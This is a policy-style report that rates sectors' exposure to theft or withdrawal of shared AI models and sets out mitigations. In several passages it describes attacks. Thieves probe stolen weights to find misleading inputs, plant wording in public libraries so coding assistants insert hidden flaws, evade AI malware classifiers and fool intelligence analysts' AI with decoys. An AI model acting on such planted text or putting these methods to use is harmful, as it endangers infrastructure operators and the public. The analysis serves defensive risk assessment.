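On 8 July 2022, engineers at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom operators, removed a filter from some of its routers, and a flood of routing data crashed the core of the network. More than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day. Shops across the country couldn't take debit cards because the payment network Interac relied on Rogers, and some people couldn't reach emergency services. The crash also cut engineers off from the network they needed for the repair, and some had no working phones.

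Automation played a part, but no language model was involved. Xona Partners, a consultancy that reviewed the failure for Canada's telecom regulator, found that an algorithm had lowered the risk rating of the change from high to low because earlier stages of the same project had gone well. A model with permission to change router settings could make a similar mistake, or an attacker could lead it into one, so the speed of harm is high.

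It is hard to tell how many networks give AI this much control. The TM Forum, an industry association, grades network automation from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself. China Mobile aimed to reach level 4 by 2025. In a 2025 survey by Nvidia, which sells AI chips to the industry, 97% of telecom respondents said they were adopting or assessing AI. Neither China Mobile's target nor the survey shows how many operators let a language model change live settings.

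Older software has made small automatic changes for years, such as shifting phone traffic between neighbouring masts, so a medium rating for authority seems fair. Outside input also rates medium, because customers' traffic affects the measurements that a network model reads, but customers can't normally give it instructions. A thief who stole such a model could look for traffic patterns that make it misjudge a fault, but would need control of many devices to produce them.

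The ratings for sharing and replacement time are the least certain, and both are medium for lack of better evidence. Operators buy much of their automation from a few equipment makers, so they could be sharing models, but there is little public information about which models those products contain. Engineers can still configure a network by hand, although more slowly and only while they stay in practice.

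### AI-written code and security tools

The IT sector spreads failures in another way, through software that thousands of organisations install. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by the US company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The agencies had installed the update because it came from a supplier they trusted.

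A stolen coding model could help someone repeat this with less effort. AI coding assistants read documentation and code from public libraries, and the thief could use the stolen copy to find wording that makes the model add a hidden flaw. The thief would then put that wording in a library and wait for programmers at a software company to use the library. The rating for outside input is therefore medium. The flaw would still have to survive the company's review and tests, and weeks might pass before customers installed the product, so the rating for speed of harm is low.

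ARI cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of professional developers said they used AI tools every day, and DIGIT reports that coding agents are among the most widely deployed agents in UK finance. Such surveys measure use better than Microsoft's and GitHub's estimates of how much code AI writes, but daily use could mean anything from asking a quick question to generating a whole program. People still approve most changes to important software, so AI's authority is medium.

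Many businesses rely on the same few companies' models for coding. In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey, Anthropic had 42% of business use of AI for coding and OpenAI had 21%, a more concentrated market than the firm found for AI overall. Businesses could replace a lost model quickly, because most programmers can open another tool the same day, and finished software keeps running without the model.

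AI security tools are more exposed to outsiders because they read files and messages that attackers send. An attacker who stole the model inside a popular tool could alter malicious files until the stolen copy classified them as safe, as Skylight's researchers did with Cylance's software.

Adoption of these tools is hard to measure because the term "AI" covers so much. ARI notes that AI programs were already scanning security logs for anomalies in the 1990s, so a vendor can truthfully say its product uses AI even if it contains no language model. The UK survey mostly records intentions. According to Lewis Silkin, many financial firms expect to use AI-driven tools to watch for attacks, find flaws and respond to incidents.

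Suppliers also seem less worried than their customers about attacks on AI itself. In a global survey by Cambridge researchers, 35% of AI vendors treated such attacks as a priority, compared with 50% of financial firms and 57% of regulators, according to Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services*. Vendors may know their products' defences better than outsiders do, but they also have a commercial reason to play the problem down.

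Security tools rate medium for authority, speed of harm, replacement time and sharing. They often block a file or isolate a computer on their own but leave larger decisions to analysts. An intruder who gets past the tool usually needs hours to find and damage something important. Security teams can replace a tool within weeks if they have another supplier ready. Sharing is rated medium mainly because few suppliers say which models they use.

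### Benefits and other public services

Government employees use AI widely, mostly for their own work. ARI cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees in the United States used an AI application at least several times a week. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. The survey and the count both predate most current models, so use is probably higher today.

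ARI's examples include reviewing drug applications, looking for abnormalities in medical images and analysing patterns of border crossings. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions has used AI to read the roughly 25,000 letters it receives each day and pick out people who need help urgently. Officials still decide what happens next, so the AI's authority is low.

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan let its unemployment system, MiDAS, accuse people of fraud automatically. Officials later reviewed more than 22,000 of these cases and found that about 93% of the accusations were wrong. People lost wages and tax refunds, and some waited years to get their money back. MiDAS was not a language model, and nobody attacked it. Harm in benefit systems tends to build up slowly, over days or weeks, but it can last a long time.

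Anyone can apply for a benefit, so much of the input to a claims system comes from outsiders. If an agency used a model to screen claims, a gang with a copy could test false claims on it until one passed, then submit thousands of variations to the agency. Criminals have filed false claims on a large scale when checks were weak. The Government Accountability Office estimated fraud in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic at $100 billion to $135 billion.

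Withdrawal is the more likely problem while officials still make the decisions. In 2025 the US government negotiated deals that offered agencies models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a dollar or less, which encouraged many agencies to use the same few models. Sharing is medium because several companies still compete for the work. Replacement time is also medium. The State Department quickly moved its chatbot to another company's model after the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic, but an agency that handles benefits would need longer to test a new model on its cases.

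### Intelligence analysis and Maven

Military and intelligence agencies give AI more sensitive work. Palantir's Maven system combines satellite images, drone video and reports to suggest targets to commanders. In May 2025, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said Maven had more than 20,000 active users. According to ARI, the Pentagon made Maven a program of record in 2026, a status that leads to long-term funding and, eventually, use throughout the military's command systems.

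ARI also reports that the military has used AI tools on classified data to find targets in Iran in real time. The CIA has said it used AI to produce its first autonomous intelligence report. The use of AI for more ordinary work is growing too. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for unclassified work, to about three million staff. Two months later it said more than a million had used it.

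Maven's formal authority is medium because it proposes targets and people approve them, but approval may be a weak check if people have to give it quickly. In a January 2026 memo that ARI quotes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Speed of harm is high because a commander can order a strike within minutes of seeing a suggested target, and nobody can undo it.

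Going back to manual work would be very hard. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A unit that lost the system couldn't find the roughly 2,000 more people it would need. Some of Maven's older image-recognition tools would keep working without a language model, but replacement time is high because Palantir had to rebuild parts of the system to replace Claude.

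Until early 2026, press reports described Claude as the only leading model on the military's classified systems. OpenAI and xAI have since agreed to supply their models. Reliance on the same model is still high, though it may fall as the OpenAI and xAI models come into use.

### What theft of a shared base model would mean for each

The same base model may serve a benefits office over the internet and an intelligence agency on a classified network cut off from the internet. Guards, background checks and isolation make the classified copy very hard to steal, but they don't protect the copies in the provider's commercial data centres. A thief will take whichever copy is easiest to reach, so if the two versions are closely related, the agency's model is only about as secret as the commercial one.

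An attacker could use the stolen copy against the benefits office straight away, because any member of the public can submit a form and see whether the office accepts it. The office could also lose service within minutes if the provider withdrew the model.

Outside input is rated medium because an enemy state can't send requests to the classified model or see its answers, but it does control part of what the model reads. The state knows that others are watching its troops and listening to its radios. With a copy of the model, it could test which arrangement of decoy vehicles looks most like a tank battalion, or which false message an analyst's AI assistant would treat as important. It could then set up the decoys or send the message on a channel it expects others to intercept.

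The attack would be less reliable than one on a benefits office. The classified version may have had further training, which made many attacks less successful in experiments by Tan and colleagues. The enemy might also never learn whether the attack worked. Analysts compare several sources, and a decoy that looks real on camera may not look real on radar.

The stolen base weights would not contain the agency's secrets. A version trained on classified material might reveal some of them, but a thief would have to take it from the classified network. The theft would still give the enemy's analysts a tool as good as the one the agency uses.

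An agency that runs a model on an isolated network would keep its service after the model was stolen, because the provider can't withdraw that copy. Replacing the copy would take longer than replacing a hosted model, because staff have to bring the new version onto the network and approve it there.

### The ratings side by side

| Sector or use | Authority | Sharing | Outside input | Speed of harm | Replacement time |
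|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Communications | Medium | Medium (weak evidence) | Medium | High | Medium (weak evidence) |
| AI-written code | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| AI security tools | Medium | Medium (weak evidence) | High | Medium | Medium (weak evidence) |
| Public services | Low | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Defence and intelligence | Medium | High | Medium | High | High |

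Defence has the largest number of high ratings, but finance is probably the easier target for a thief with a stolen copy of a model. A criminal can send a bank a forged invoice and learn within hours whether it worked. Defence would suffer more than finance if the provider withdrew its model, at least on systems that the provider hosts or has to keep updating.

Authority is the rating most likely to change soon. None of the six is high now, largely because organisations still want a person to approve important actions. If banks let AI make credit and risk decisions on its own by 2031, as most participants in the SAS and Microsoft study expect, finance would be high on three of the five criteria. Public services could change faster, since an agency with a backlog of claims and too few staff has an obvious reason to let the model decide simple claims.

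The table also understates the importance of communications and IT, because it rates the harm to each sector's own operators. In the Rogers failure, much of the harm fell on shops and on people trying to call an ambulance.

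## Exposure of health care, energy, water and transport

A wrong decision by a hospital, grid operator, water utility or railway can injure people, so it matters what these operators let a model do. Most of their AI does office work or advises staff, and much less controls equipment. The five criteria used for finance and the other sectors apply here too, but adoption is much easier to measure in hospitals than in power stations or waterworks.

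### AI in hospitals and clinics

Language models have entered medicine mainly as scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. The clinician then reviews, edits and signs it, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account from the Cleveland Clinic. In a January 2026 survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, 29% of respondents used scribes or similar voice tools, up from 20% in April 2025. The American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* puts the share of doctors using AI for visit notes, charts and billing codes at 28% in 2026, up from 21% in 2024.

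It is less clear how many doctors use AI at all. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* gives a figure of over 80%, while TechTarget reports 72% from the AMA's 2026 survey of 2,051 doctors. Both figures include doctors who use AI only for summaries of medical research, the most common use.

One supplier can dominate the market for AI scribes. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 1,003 British family doctors in August 2025 and found that 14% used a scribe. Of those users, 86% used Heidi Health. Nearly a third of users said errors came up often or always, including 14% who reported errors with significant or critical implications.

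An AI scribe drafts the doctor's notes from what is said during a visit, including what the patient says. A patient with a stolen copy of the scribe's model could test phrases in advance to find ones that make it record a diagnosis the doctor never made, as someone seeking opioids might. But the doctor reads the note before signing it and still has to write the prescription, so the patient gains little unless the doctor has stopped reading carefully.

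Hospitals have also been adding generative AI to their electronic record systems. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals used it there and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Generative AI has overtaken older forms of hospital AI, according to the title of a newer study, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

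Predictive AI scores each patient's risks, such as the risk of getting worse overnight, and hospitals use the scores to decide who needs attention first. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those hospitals, more than 90% used it to predict risks for inpatients, and about 45% used it to recommend treatments. Use grew fastest in office work, with the share using it for billing rising from 36% to 61% and for scheduling from 51% to 67%.

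Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplies their records software. Adoption of predictive AI was 90% among the market leader's customers and 50% among other hospitals. These rates imply that, among the 2,080 hospitals that responded, roughly 70% of those using predictive AI were customers of the market leader. They don't necessarily run identical models, since half of the hospitals using predictive AI also had models they developed themselves.

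A shared triage model can fail in many hospitals without an attacker. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the records company Epic had supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. At the University of Michigan's hospital it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Someone who stole the model would find it hard to exploit this weakness, because the model uses test results and vital signs that the hospital measures itself. Anyone able to change those records is already inside the hospital's network and has simpler ways to do harm.

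By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. This figure counts products on the market, each of which may be used in hundreds of hospitals or in none. The closest adoption figure for imaging comes from the AMA survey, in which 17% of doctors used AI to assist with diagnosis in 2026. That includes diagnosis without images, so it does not reliably measure how many scans AI reads.

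Even a model that only advises can change how many people a hospital needs. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI scored each mammogram and radiologists read most low-risk ones once instead of twice, which cut their readings by 44%. If a screening service planned its staffing around that reduction and then lost the model, its radiologists would have to do 79% more readings to return to double reading (100 ÷ 56 = 1.79).

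Hospital AI rarely controls equipment, and Chang and colleagues didn't ask about this use in their survey. Some insulin pumps adjust doses automatically, but they run small, specialised algorithms unrelated to a stolen language model.

Authority in health care is therefore low and sharing is high. Outside input is medium, because patients speak to scribes and send messages but can't write their own test results. Speed of harm is also medium, since a missed warning may take hours to injure someone. Replacement time is medium too, because a doctor can type notes the same day, but a screening service might need months to find more radiologists.

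### The attack on Change Healthcare

Hospitals have already experienced the sudden loss of Change Healthcare, a supplier that most of them shared. This clearinghouse, part of the US company UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It handled 15 billion claims a year, nearly 40% of the US total, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*.

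The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare was not an AI failure. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty*, UnitedHealth's chief executive, Witty (2024), told Congress that criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal that had no multi-factor authentication, so a password was enough. They got in on 12 February, copied data, and encrypted Change's systems on 21 February. The company then disconnected Change's data centres to contain the attack, which stopped much of the service for customers whose own computers were unaffected.

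In the third week after the Change Healthcare cyberattack, nearly 1,000 hospitals answered an American Hospital Association survey. *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024) reports that 94% had suffered financially and 74% saw a direct effect on patient care. Nearly 40% said patients were having difficulty getting care because insurers were slow to approve it. Of the 82% with cash-flow problems, more than a third said the attack affected over half their revenue, and nearly 60% said it affected revenue by $1 million a day or more.

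The association represents hospitals and was pressing for financial help, so it had reason to stress the damage. But individual cases suggest that the sums were large. HFMA's *Congressional hearings on the Change Healthcare cyberattack* reports that a US senator described a Wyoming hospital where a 26-day delay left a backlog of 17,000 claims and $20 million unpaid.

In an American Hospital Association survey, 67% of hospitals said that switching to another clearinghouse was difficult or very difficult. Most had workarounds, such as sending claims by hand, but 81% found them only somewhat successful and 11% found them unsuccessful.

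Parts of the service came back at very different times. Witty said that 99% of the pharmacies Change had served could process claims by 7 March, 15 days after the encryption. Change's payment processing was at about 86% of its earlier level by 1 May, after 70 days. The clearinghouse for medical claims came back in November, after about nine months, according to KFF Health News' *Change Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack* (2024). Many customers had moved to competitors by then, partly because UnitedHealth itself sent work to them.

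Many hospitals expected disruption to continue after their supplier recovered. AHA's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* reports that 60% of hospitals would need between two weeks and three months to return to normal once Change was fully working again. This figure must be the hospitals' estimate, because it comes from the March survey, when much of the service was still down.

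Emergency money kept many providers going. UnitedHealth had lent or advanced more than $6.5 billion by late April, according to Witty, and its loans for the year reached $9.03 billion, of which providers had repaid about half (Becker's Hospital Review, *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*). Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, advanced about $3.3 billion more, according to the AAFP, a family doctors' association. The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024. It also exposed data on about 193 million people, according to the AAFP's *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024).

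If a widely used billing model disappeared, the first weeks might resemble those after the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, UnitedHealth's claims clearinghouse. Hospital staff would have to prepare claims by hand, money would arrive late, and competitors would receive thousands of new customers at once. But clearinghouses and insurers would still be working, so a hospital could send every claim its staff finished. As one of the largest companies in the world, UnitedHealth could lend billions, which a small supplier of medical AI could not do for its customers.

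Attackers could use a stolen model that is good at hacking to search thousands of suppliers at once for openings like Change's unprotected portal. When an attack forces a hospital to work without its computers, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million, according to a source cited in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Given WannaCry and the Change attack, health care's exposure should be rated high.

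### AI in power companies

Energy companies used machine learning for forecasting and maintenance long before chatbots existed. ARI lists three current uses: predicting equipment failures, spotting unusual events on the grid and managing energy use. It also cites a 2024 US Department of Energy report that describes how generative AI could help with planning, permits and grid operations. ARI does not give the share of utilities that use AI for any of these purposes.

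General business surveys don't show how many utilities use AI to advise control room staff or operate equipment. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys companies about AI every year, but it groups electricity, gas and water suppliers together, and its headline figure includes uses such as a chatbot in the accounts department. The energy ratings therefore depend on known examples.

In energy companies' offices, AI is mostly used to read documents. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in 2024 that it would install a generative AI tool at Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power station, to help staff search millions of pages of documents. PJM, which runs the largest US power grid, is working with Google on AI to speed up its review of requests to connect new power plants. If a provider withdrew the models behind these tools, engineers would search and review more slowly, but power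 would keep flowing.

Forecasting has a more direct effect on the grid, because operators schedule power stations to meet the demand they expect. Suppose an attacker tampers with the data fed to a forecasting model, and the forecast comes out 5% too low on a day when demand reaches 30,000 megawatts. Scheduled supply would then be 1,500 megawatts short, roughly the output of one large power station. Operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of a large station, and they can see demand rising above the forecast hours before the peak. The error would probably raise costs and leave less reserve than usual, though a second failure that day would be dangerous.

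The thief would also need to steal the right model. Forecasting models are usually specialised programs trained on weather and meter readings, so the weights of a leading language model would not help the thief find inputs that mislead them. The same is true of many maintenance models, which look for patterns in vibration, temperature or gas dissolved in a transformer's oil. An operator that can no longer use its maintenance model can go back to inspecting equipment on fixed dates.

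In 2025, California's grid operator announced a control-room pilot of a generative AI tool that reads reports of planned equipment outages, a job engineers had done by hand. The tool is advisory, but the reports it reads affect which lines operators can safely rely on.

### Whether a stolen language model threatens grid control

None of the examples from Diablo Canyon, PJM or California has a language model in a control loop, where its output would change equipment directly and new measurements would then go back to it. Some warnings about model theft suggest that a thief could cause a blackout by manipulating the AI that runs the grid, but this would require a language model in such a loop.

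Language models are poorly suited to real-time grid control. A protective relay, which disconnects a faulty line, has to act in about a tenth of a second or less, and the system that balances generation against demand sends new instructions every few seconds. A language model often takes longer than this to write a sentence. It may also give different answers to the same question, which ARI notes is a concern among Department of Energy researchers. Grid engineers already have faster software whose behaviour they can test, and US and allied security agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions in operational technology.

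This evidence is indirect. It comes from a few public examples, and a utility may have connected a language model to its controls without announcing it. Other kinds of AI do act automatically in the power system. Tesla's Autobidder software, for example, buys and sells electricity for large batteries. But these systems don't run on the weights of a leading language model.

Hackers have disrupted energy supplies without any AI to manipulate. In December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. In 2021, criminals encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline for five days because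 it couldn't be sure how far the intruders had got.

A stolen model could help with attacks like these, which is a much better reason for power companies to worry about theft than the idea that language models run the grid.

### A wrong recommendation in the control room

The CSIRO scenario, in which a tampered document leads a grid assistant to suggest an unsafe action, is more realistic because it needs only an assistant that gives advice. Thapa and colleagues add that the bad advice may strain neighbouring systems and that other tools may reuse the false information. Whether the advice causes a blackout depends on the checks between the assistant and the equipment.

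A hypothetical city needs 900 megawatts and gets it over three lines, each able to carry 500. Normally each line carries 300. With one line out for maintenance, the other two carry 450 each, which is still safe. An AI assistant reads a false notice, wrongly concludes that one of these two lines has a dangerous fault, and recommends disconnecting it. That would leave the last line to carry all 900 megawatts.

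The operator can check the measurements first. If the second line had a serious fault, relays would probably have disconnected it already, and its current and voltage would look abnormal. An operator with forty other alarms may skip this check, particularly if the assistant has been right for months.

Many control rooms also require a written switching order that a second person reviews. This helps only if the reviewer checks the order against the state of the grid and not just against the assistant's recommendation, because both people might trust the assistant for the same reason.

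Contingency analysis software is a better safeguard. It uses the laws of electricity and live measurements to calculate what would happen if a line went out of service. It would show 900 megawatts on a line rated for 500. The false notice wouldn't affect the calculation, because the software never reads it.

If each of these checks misses one bad recommendation in ten and they fail independently, one in a thousand gets through. If the reviewer always agrees with the operator, the review adds nothing and one in a hundred gets through.

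If the operator disconnects the second line anyway, the third line overheats and its relay disconnects it to prevent damage, leaving the city without power. If the wider grid is then out of balance, automatic systems cut off some customers elsewhere to help contain the failure. Since nothing is broken, the operator can usually reconnect the second line and start restoring supply fairly soon.

A bad recommendation to change a relay's settings could do more harm. Thapa and colleagues include protection settings among the things that bad advice might alter. Entering a wrong setting gives the operator no immediate warning, but the relay may fail to act during a storm months later or may disconnect a healthy line.

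The North American blackout of August 2003, which did not involve AI, shows that several checks can fail on the same afternoon. Alarm software at an Ohio power company stopped working, and its operators didn't realise for more than an hour. The regional coordinator's analysis software was also malfunctioning. Overloaded lines sagged into trees and disconnected one after another, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

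Energy rates low on authority. It rates high on speed of harm because a disturbance can spread across a region in seconds. Outside input rates low because most input comes from staff and internal systems, though ARI warns that attackers could corrupt the sensor data that newer grid controls depend on. Sharing rates medium, but the evidence is weak. Replacement time rates low as long as operators can still run the grid with conventional forecasts and analysis.

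### Water utilities and attackers with a stolen model

Water companies can use AI to find leaks, predict demand and choose the cheapest hours to run pumps. Their staff can also use public chatbots. Eurostat combines water with electricity and gas, so its figure is not a reliable measure of how many water utilities use AI in the office, to advise operators or to control pumps. ARI describes water as something data centres need, which is different from water companies' dependence on AI.

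Low use of AI would protect a utility from attacks on its own models and from losing one, but it would not keep intruders out. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly nine in ten serve 10,000 people or fewer. At a small system, the person who tests the water may also repair the pumps and look after the computers.

US inspections suggest that many water utilities have weak basic security. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in May 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic legal requirements, such as the requirement to assess their risks. Some still used default passwords or shared one login among all staff. In November 2024 the agency's inspector general reported that a scan of 1,062 drinking water systems had found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, which serve about 27 million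 people.

Regulators have less power to force improvements than the ECB has over banks. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and water industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement that October.

In November 2023 a group linked to Iran's military took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation, and customers did not lose water. The attack was part of a campaign that compromised at least 75 Israeli-made controllers of the same type, including 34 at US water and wastewater facilities. Many of the devices were connected to the internet with the manufacturer's default password, 1111. In January 2024 intruders made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, a small town in Texas.

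These cases show that utilities are vulnerable, but an attacker doesn't need the world's best hacking model to enter the password 1111. Model theft adds little to the danger for a utility with security that weak. It adds more for utilities that have changed their passwords and closed the obvious openings but have nobody watching for a skilled intruder. Until now, they may have been safe mainly because skilled hackers had little reason to spend a week attacking a town of 8,000 people.

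An AI model could make each attempt to break into a water utility cheap. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest simulated network costs $168, so at that price, one attempt on each of 1,000 utilities would cost $168,000. Real utilities would need different amounts of work, and some have control equipment that the model can't reach. Still, the sum is small for a government that wants access to many towns' water systems before a crisis, and if it ran the model from stolen weights, no provider would see the attempts.

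Chinese state hackers have shown interest in small utilities. The security company Dragos reported in 2025 that one group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people.

Physical limits give a water utility time to react. In February 2021 a Florida sheriff said that an intruder at Oldsmar's water plant had raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic treatment chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator saw it happen and changed it back. Investigators later could not confirm a break-in, and a former city manager said an employee had probably made a mistake. Whatever the cause, the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes and would have had to pass other sensors first, according to officials.

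Water therefore rates low for authority, outside input and replacement time, and medium for speed of harm. Sharing is impossible to rate without knowing which models the utilities use. Water rates high for break-ins by someone with a stolen model.

### Scheduling and driverless vehicles

Transport companies use software to decide which crew, train or lorry goes where. According to ARI, the US Department of Transportation uses machine learning to predict flight delays. These examples don't show how many airlines or railways use AI for scheduling, and traditional optimisation software still does much of the scheduling. Even a good survey would produce unreliable figures, because a company may call the same program AI one year and not the next.

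Scheduling software has disrupted air travel without any AI failure or attack. After a winter storm in December 2022, Southwest Airlines' crew-scheduling system couldn't keep up with the changes, and staff had to match crews to aircraft by phone. The airline cancelled almost 17,000 flights and stranded more than two million passengers. An airline that lost the use of an AI scheduling model on a busy day could face similar disruption, especially if few people remember how to schedule crews by hand.

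A backup that runs the same software or AI model as the main system may fail in the same way. In August 2023 Britain's air traffic control system received an unusual but valid flight plan that contained two points with the same name. The main computer couldn't process it and shut down for safety. The backup ran the same program, received the same plan and shut down too, all within 20 seconds. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers.

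A scheduling model would be harder for attackers to mislead than a chatbot, because most of its input comes from the company's own systems. Railways also use interlocking, which is signalling logic that prevents two trains from getting clear signals for conflicting routes, regardless of the timetable. Scheduling rates medium for authority, speed of harm and replacement time. It also rates medium for sharing, though the evidence for that rating is weak, and low for outside input.

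A driverless car has to carry its driving model on board, because it can't wait for a braking command from a data centre. An attacker can therefore obtain the weights by buying a car with driver assistance and removing its computer, without breaking into the developer's network. In 2023 three researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used equipment worth about €600 to disturb the power supply of a Tesla driving computer at the right moment. This gave them full access to the computer, and they extracted code and data from it.

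In 2019 researchers at the Chinese company Tencent found that three small stickers on the road could make a Tesla steer towards the opposite lane. Tesla replied that a driver can take over at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. A robotaxi has no driver, but it usually has several kinds of sensor and a detailed map, so stickers that cause errors in its camera system might not change how it steers.

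Robotaxis are still rare compared with ordinary cars. In December 2025, Waymo, the largest US operator, recalled its fleet of 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes passed stopped school buses. All of them needed the same correction, which Waymo could send as a software update. Similarly, an attack developed on one car's model could work on thousands of others.

Withdrawing its driving model would stop a driverless fleet completely. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country, and General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's passengers could take a taxi or a Waymo instead, but a city whose buses all ran on one driving model would have no such substitute.

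Driverless vehicles rate high on authority, outside input, speed of harm and replacement time. They rate medium on sharing because several companies have their own models, although every car in a fleet runs the same one.

### All sectors by route of harm

The table's rating for attacks on a sector's own AI is the median of the sector's ratings for authority, outside input and speed of harm. The rating for withdrawal is the lower of those for sharing and replacement time, because losing a model does widespread damage only if many operators use it and can't quickly replace it. The break-in rating is a judgement about how weak a sector's defences are and how much harm an intruder could do.

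| Sector or use | Break-ins aided by a stolen model | Attacks on the sector's own AI | Withdrawal of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | High | Medium | Medium |
| Information technology | High | Medium | Medium for security tools, low for coding |
| Water | High | Low | Low |
| Finance | Medium | High | Medium |
| Driverless vehicles | Medium | High | Medium |
| Defence and intelligence | Medium | Medium | High |
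| Communications | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Transport scheduling | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Public services | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Energy | Medium | Low | Low |

The ranking of sectors depends most on their exposure to break-ins, because criminals and governments already break into all of them. Attacks on a sector's own AI count next, followed by withdrawal of the AI it relies on. IT ranks near the top because one intrusion can reach thousands of customers, as the one at SolarWinds did.

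The table ranks sectors by how much a model theft would add to the danger. Energy comes last because large power companies generally have better defences than hospitals or small waterworks. In the United States, they also have to meet mandatory cybersecurity standards. But a long blackout would disable every other sector in the table, so someone who gave more weight to the size of the harm could reasonably rate break-ins at energy companies as high, which would put energy level with water.

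Energy would also change the most if AI gained authority to act. Raising AI's authority from low to high would move energy's middle rating for attacks from low to high, because grid failures spread quickly. Public services would make the same jump because anyone can submit a claim. Communications, defence and AI security tools would go from medium to high. Water would rise only to medium because stored water gives people time to respond, and health care would stay at medium unless patients also gained more influence over the inputs to its models.

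Public services will probably change first because they have backlogs of simple claims. Telecom operators may follow, since they already aim for networks that run with little human help. In hospitals, billing and scheduling will likely come before treatment, judging by their growth in the survey by Chang and colleagues. Grid operators have the most testing to do before they can let a model switch a line, and they can get much of the benefit from a model that only advises.

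## Measures that limit the damage

Operators can limit the loss from a theft by letting a model advise but not act. Other measures make theft less likely, keep attackers' text away from the model, or shorten recovery. Each measure changes a particular term in the loss formulas.

| Term | What operators can do | What providers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft (p) | Guard any local copy | Strengthen weight security |
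| Chance that an attacker reaches the model's input (r) | Restrict whose documents and messages the model reads | Little |
| Chance that the attack then works (w) | Put fixed rules and other checks around the model | Keep filters outside the weights, or change the model |
| Loss per day (d) | Limit what the model may do | Little |
| Replacement time (T) | List models, rehearse manual work, test a second model | Warn customers early, prepare a replacement |
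| Chance of a withdrawal (v) | Nothing | Secure the stolen model's users without switching it off |
| Break-ins with the stolen model (n × u × D) | Patch, and separate equipment from office networks | Give trusted defenders equally good models |

Weight security is the only measure here that reduces all three kinds of loss, because the chance of theft appears in every formula.

Few researchers have tested any of these measures in working infrastructure. Thapa and colleagues point out that researchers usually evaluate defences offline, on models they can inspect. Operators have to keep a service running on a model they can't inspect, with little time for tests. The review concludes that changing the model is rarely enough, and that the best defences limit how far a failure spreads and leave people able to step in.

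### Inventories and supplier contracts

The main official advice for operators of physical equipment is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), published jointly by nine security agencies from seven countries. This voluntary guidance advises operators to list every AI component in their operational technology (OT) and everything that relies on it. It also says that suppliers should disclose how their products use AI and where the models run, and that operators should control whether AI features are on.

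An up-to-date list of the AI models in each product shortens the detection and decision parts of replacement time. Suppose a hospital uses 40 products that might contain a stolen model, and one employee needs half a day to get an answer from each supplier. Finding the affected products would take 20 working days, compared with minutes if the hospital had a list.

The agencies also want suppliers to tell operators if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. A stolen model may still give good advice, so that requirement might not cover theft, and an operator should add it to the contract. The clause could require a warning within 72 hours of learning that someone has copied any version the operator uses, including a fine-tuned one. A software supplier can pass on only what the model's provider tells it, so it needs the same clause in its contract with the provider. A large bank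 can probably negotiate this, but a small water utility usually has to accept standard terms.

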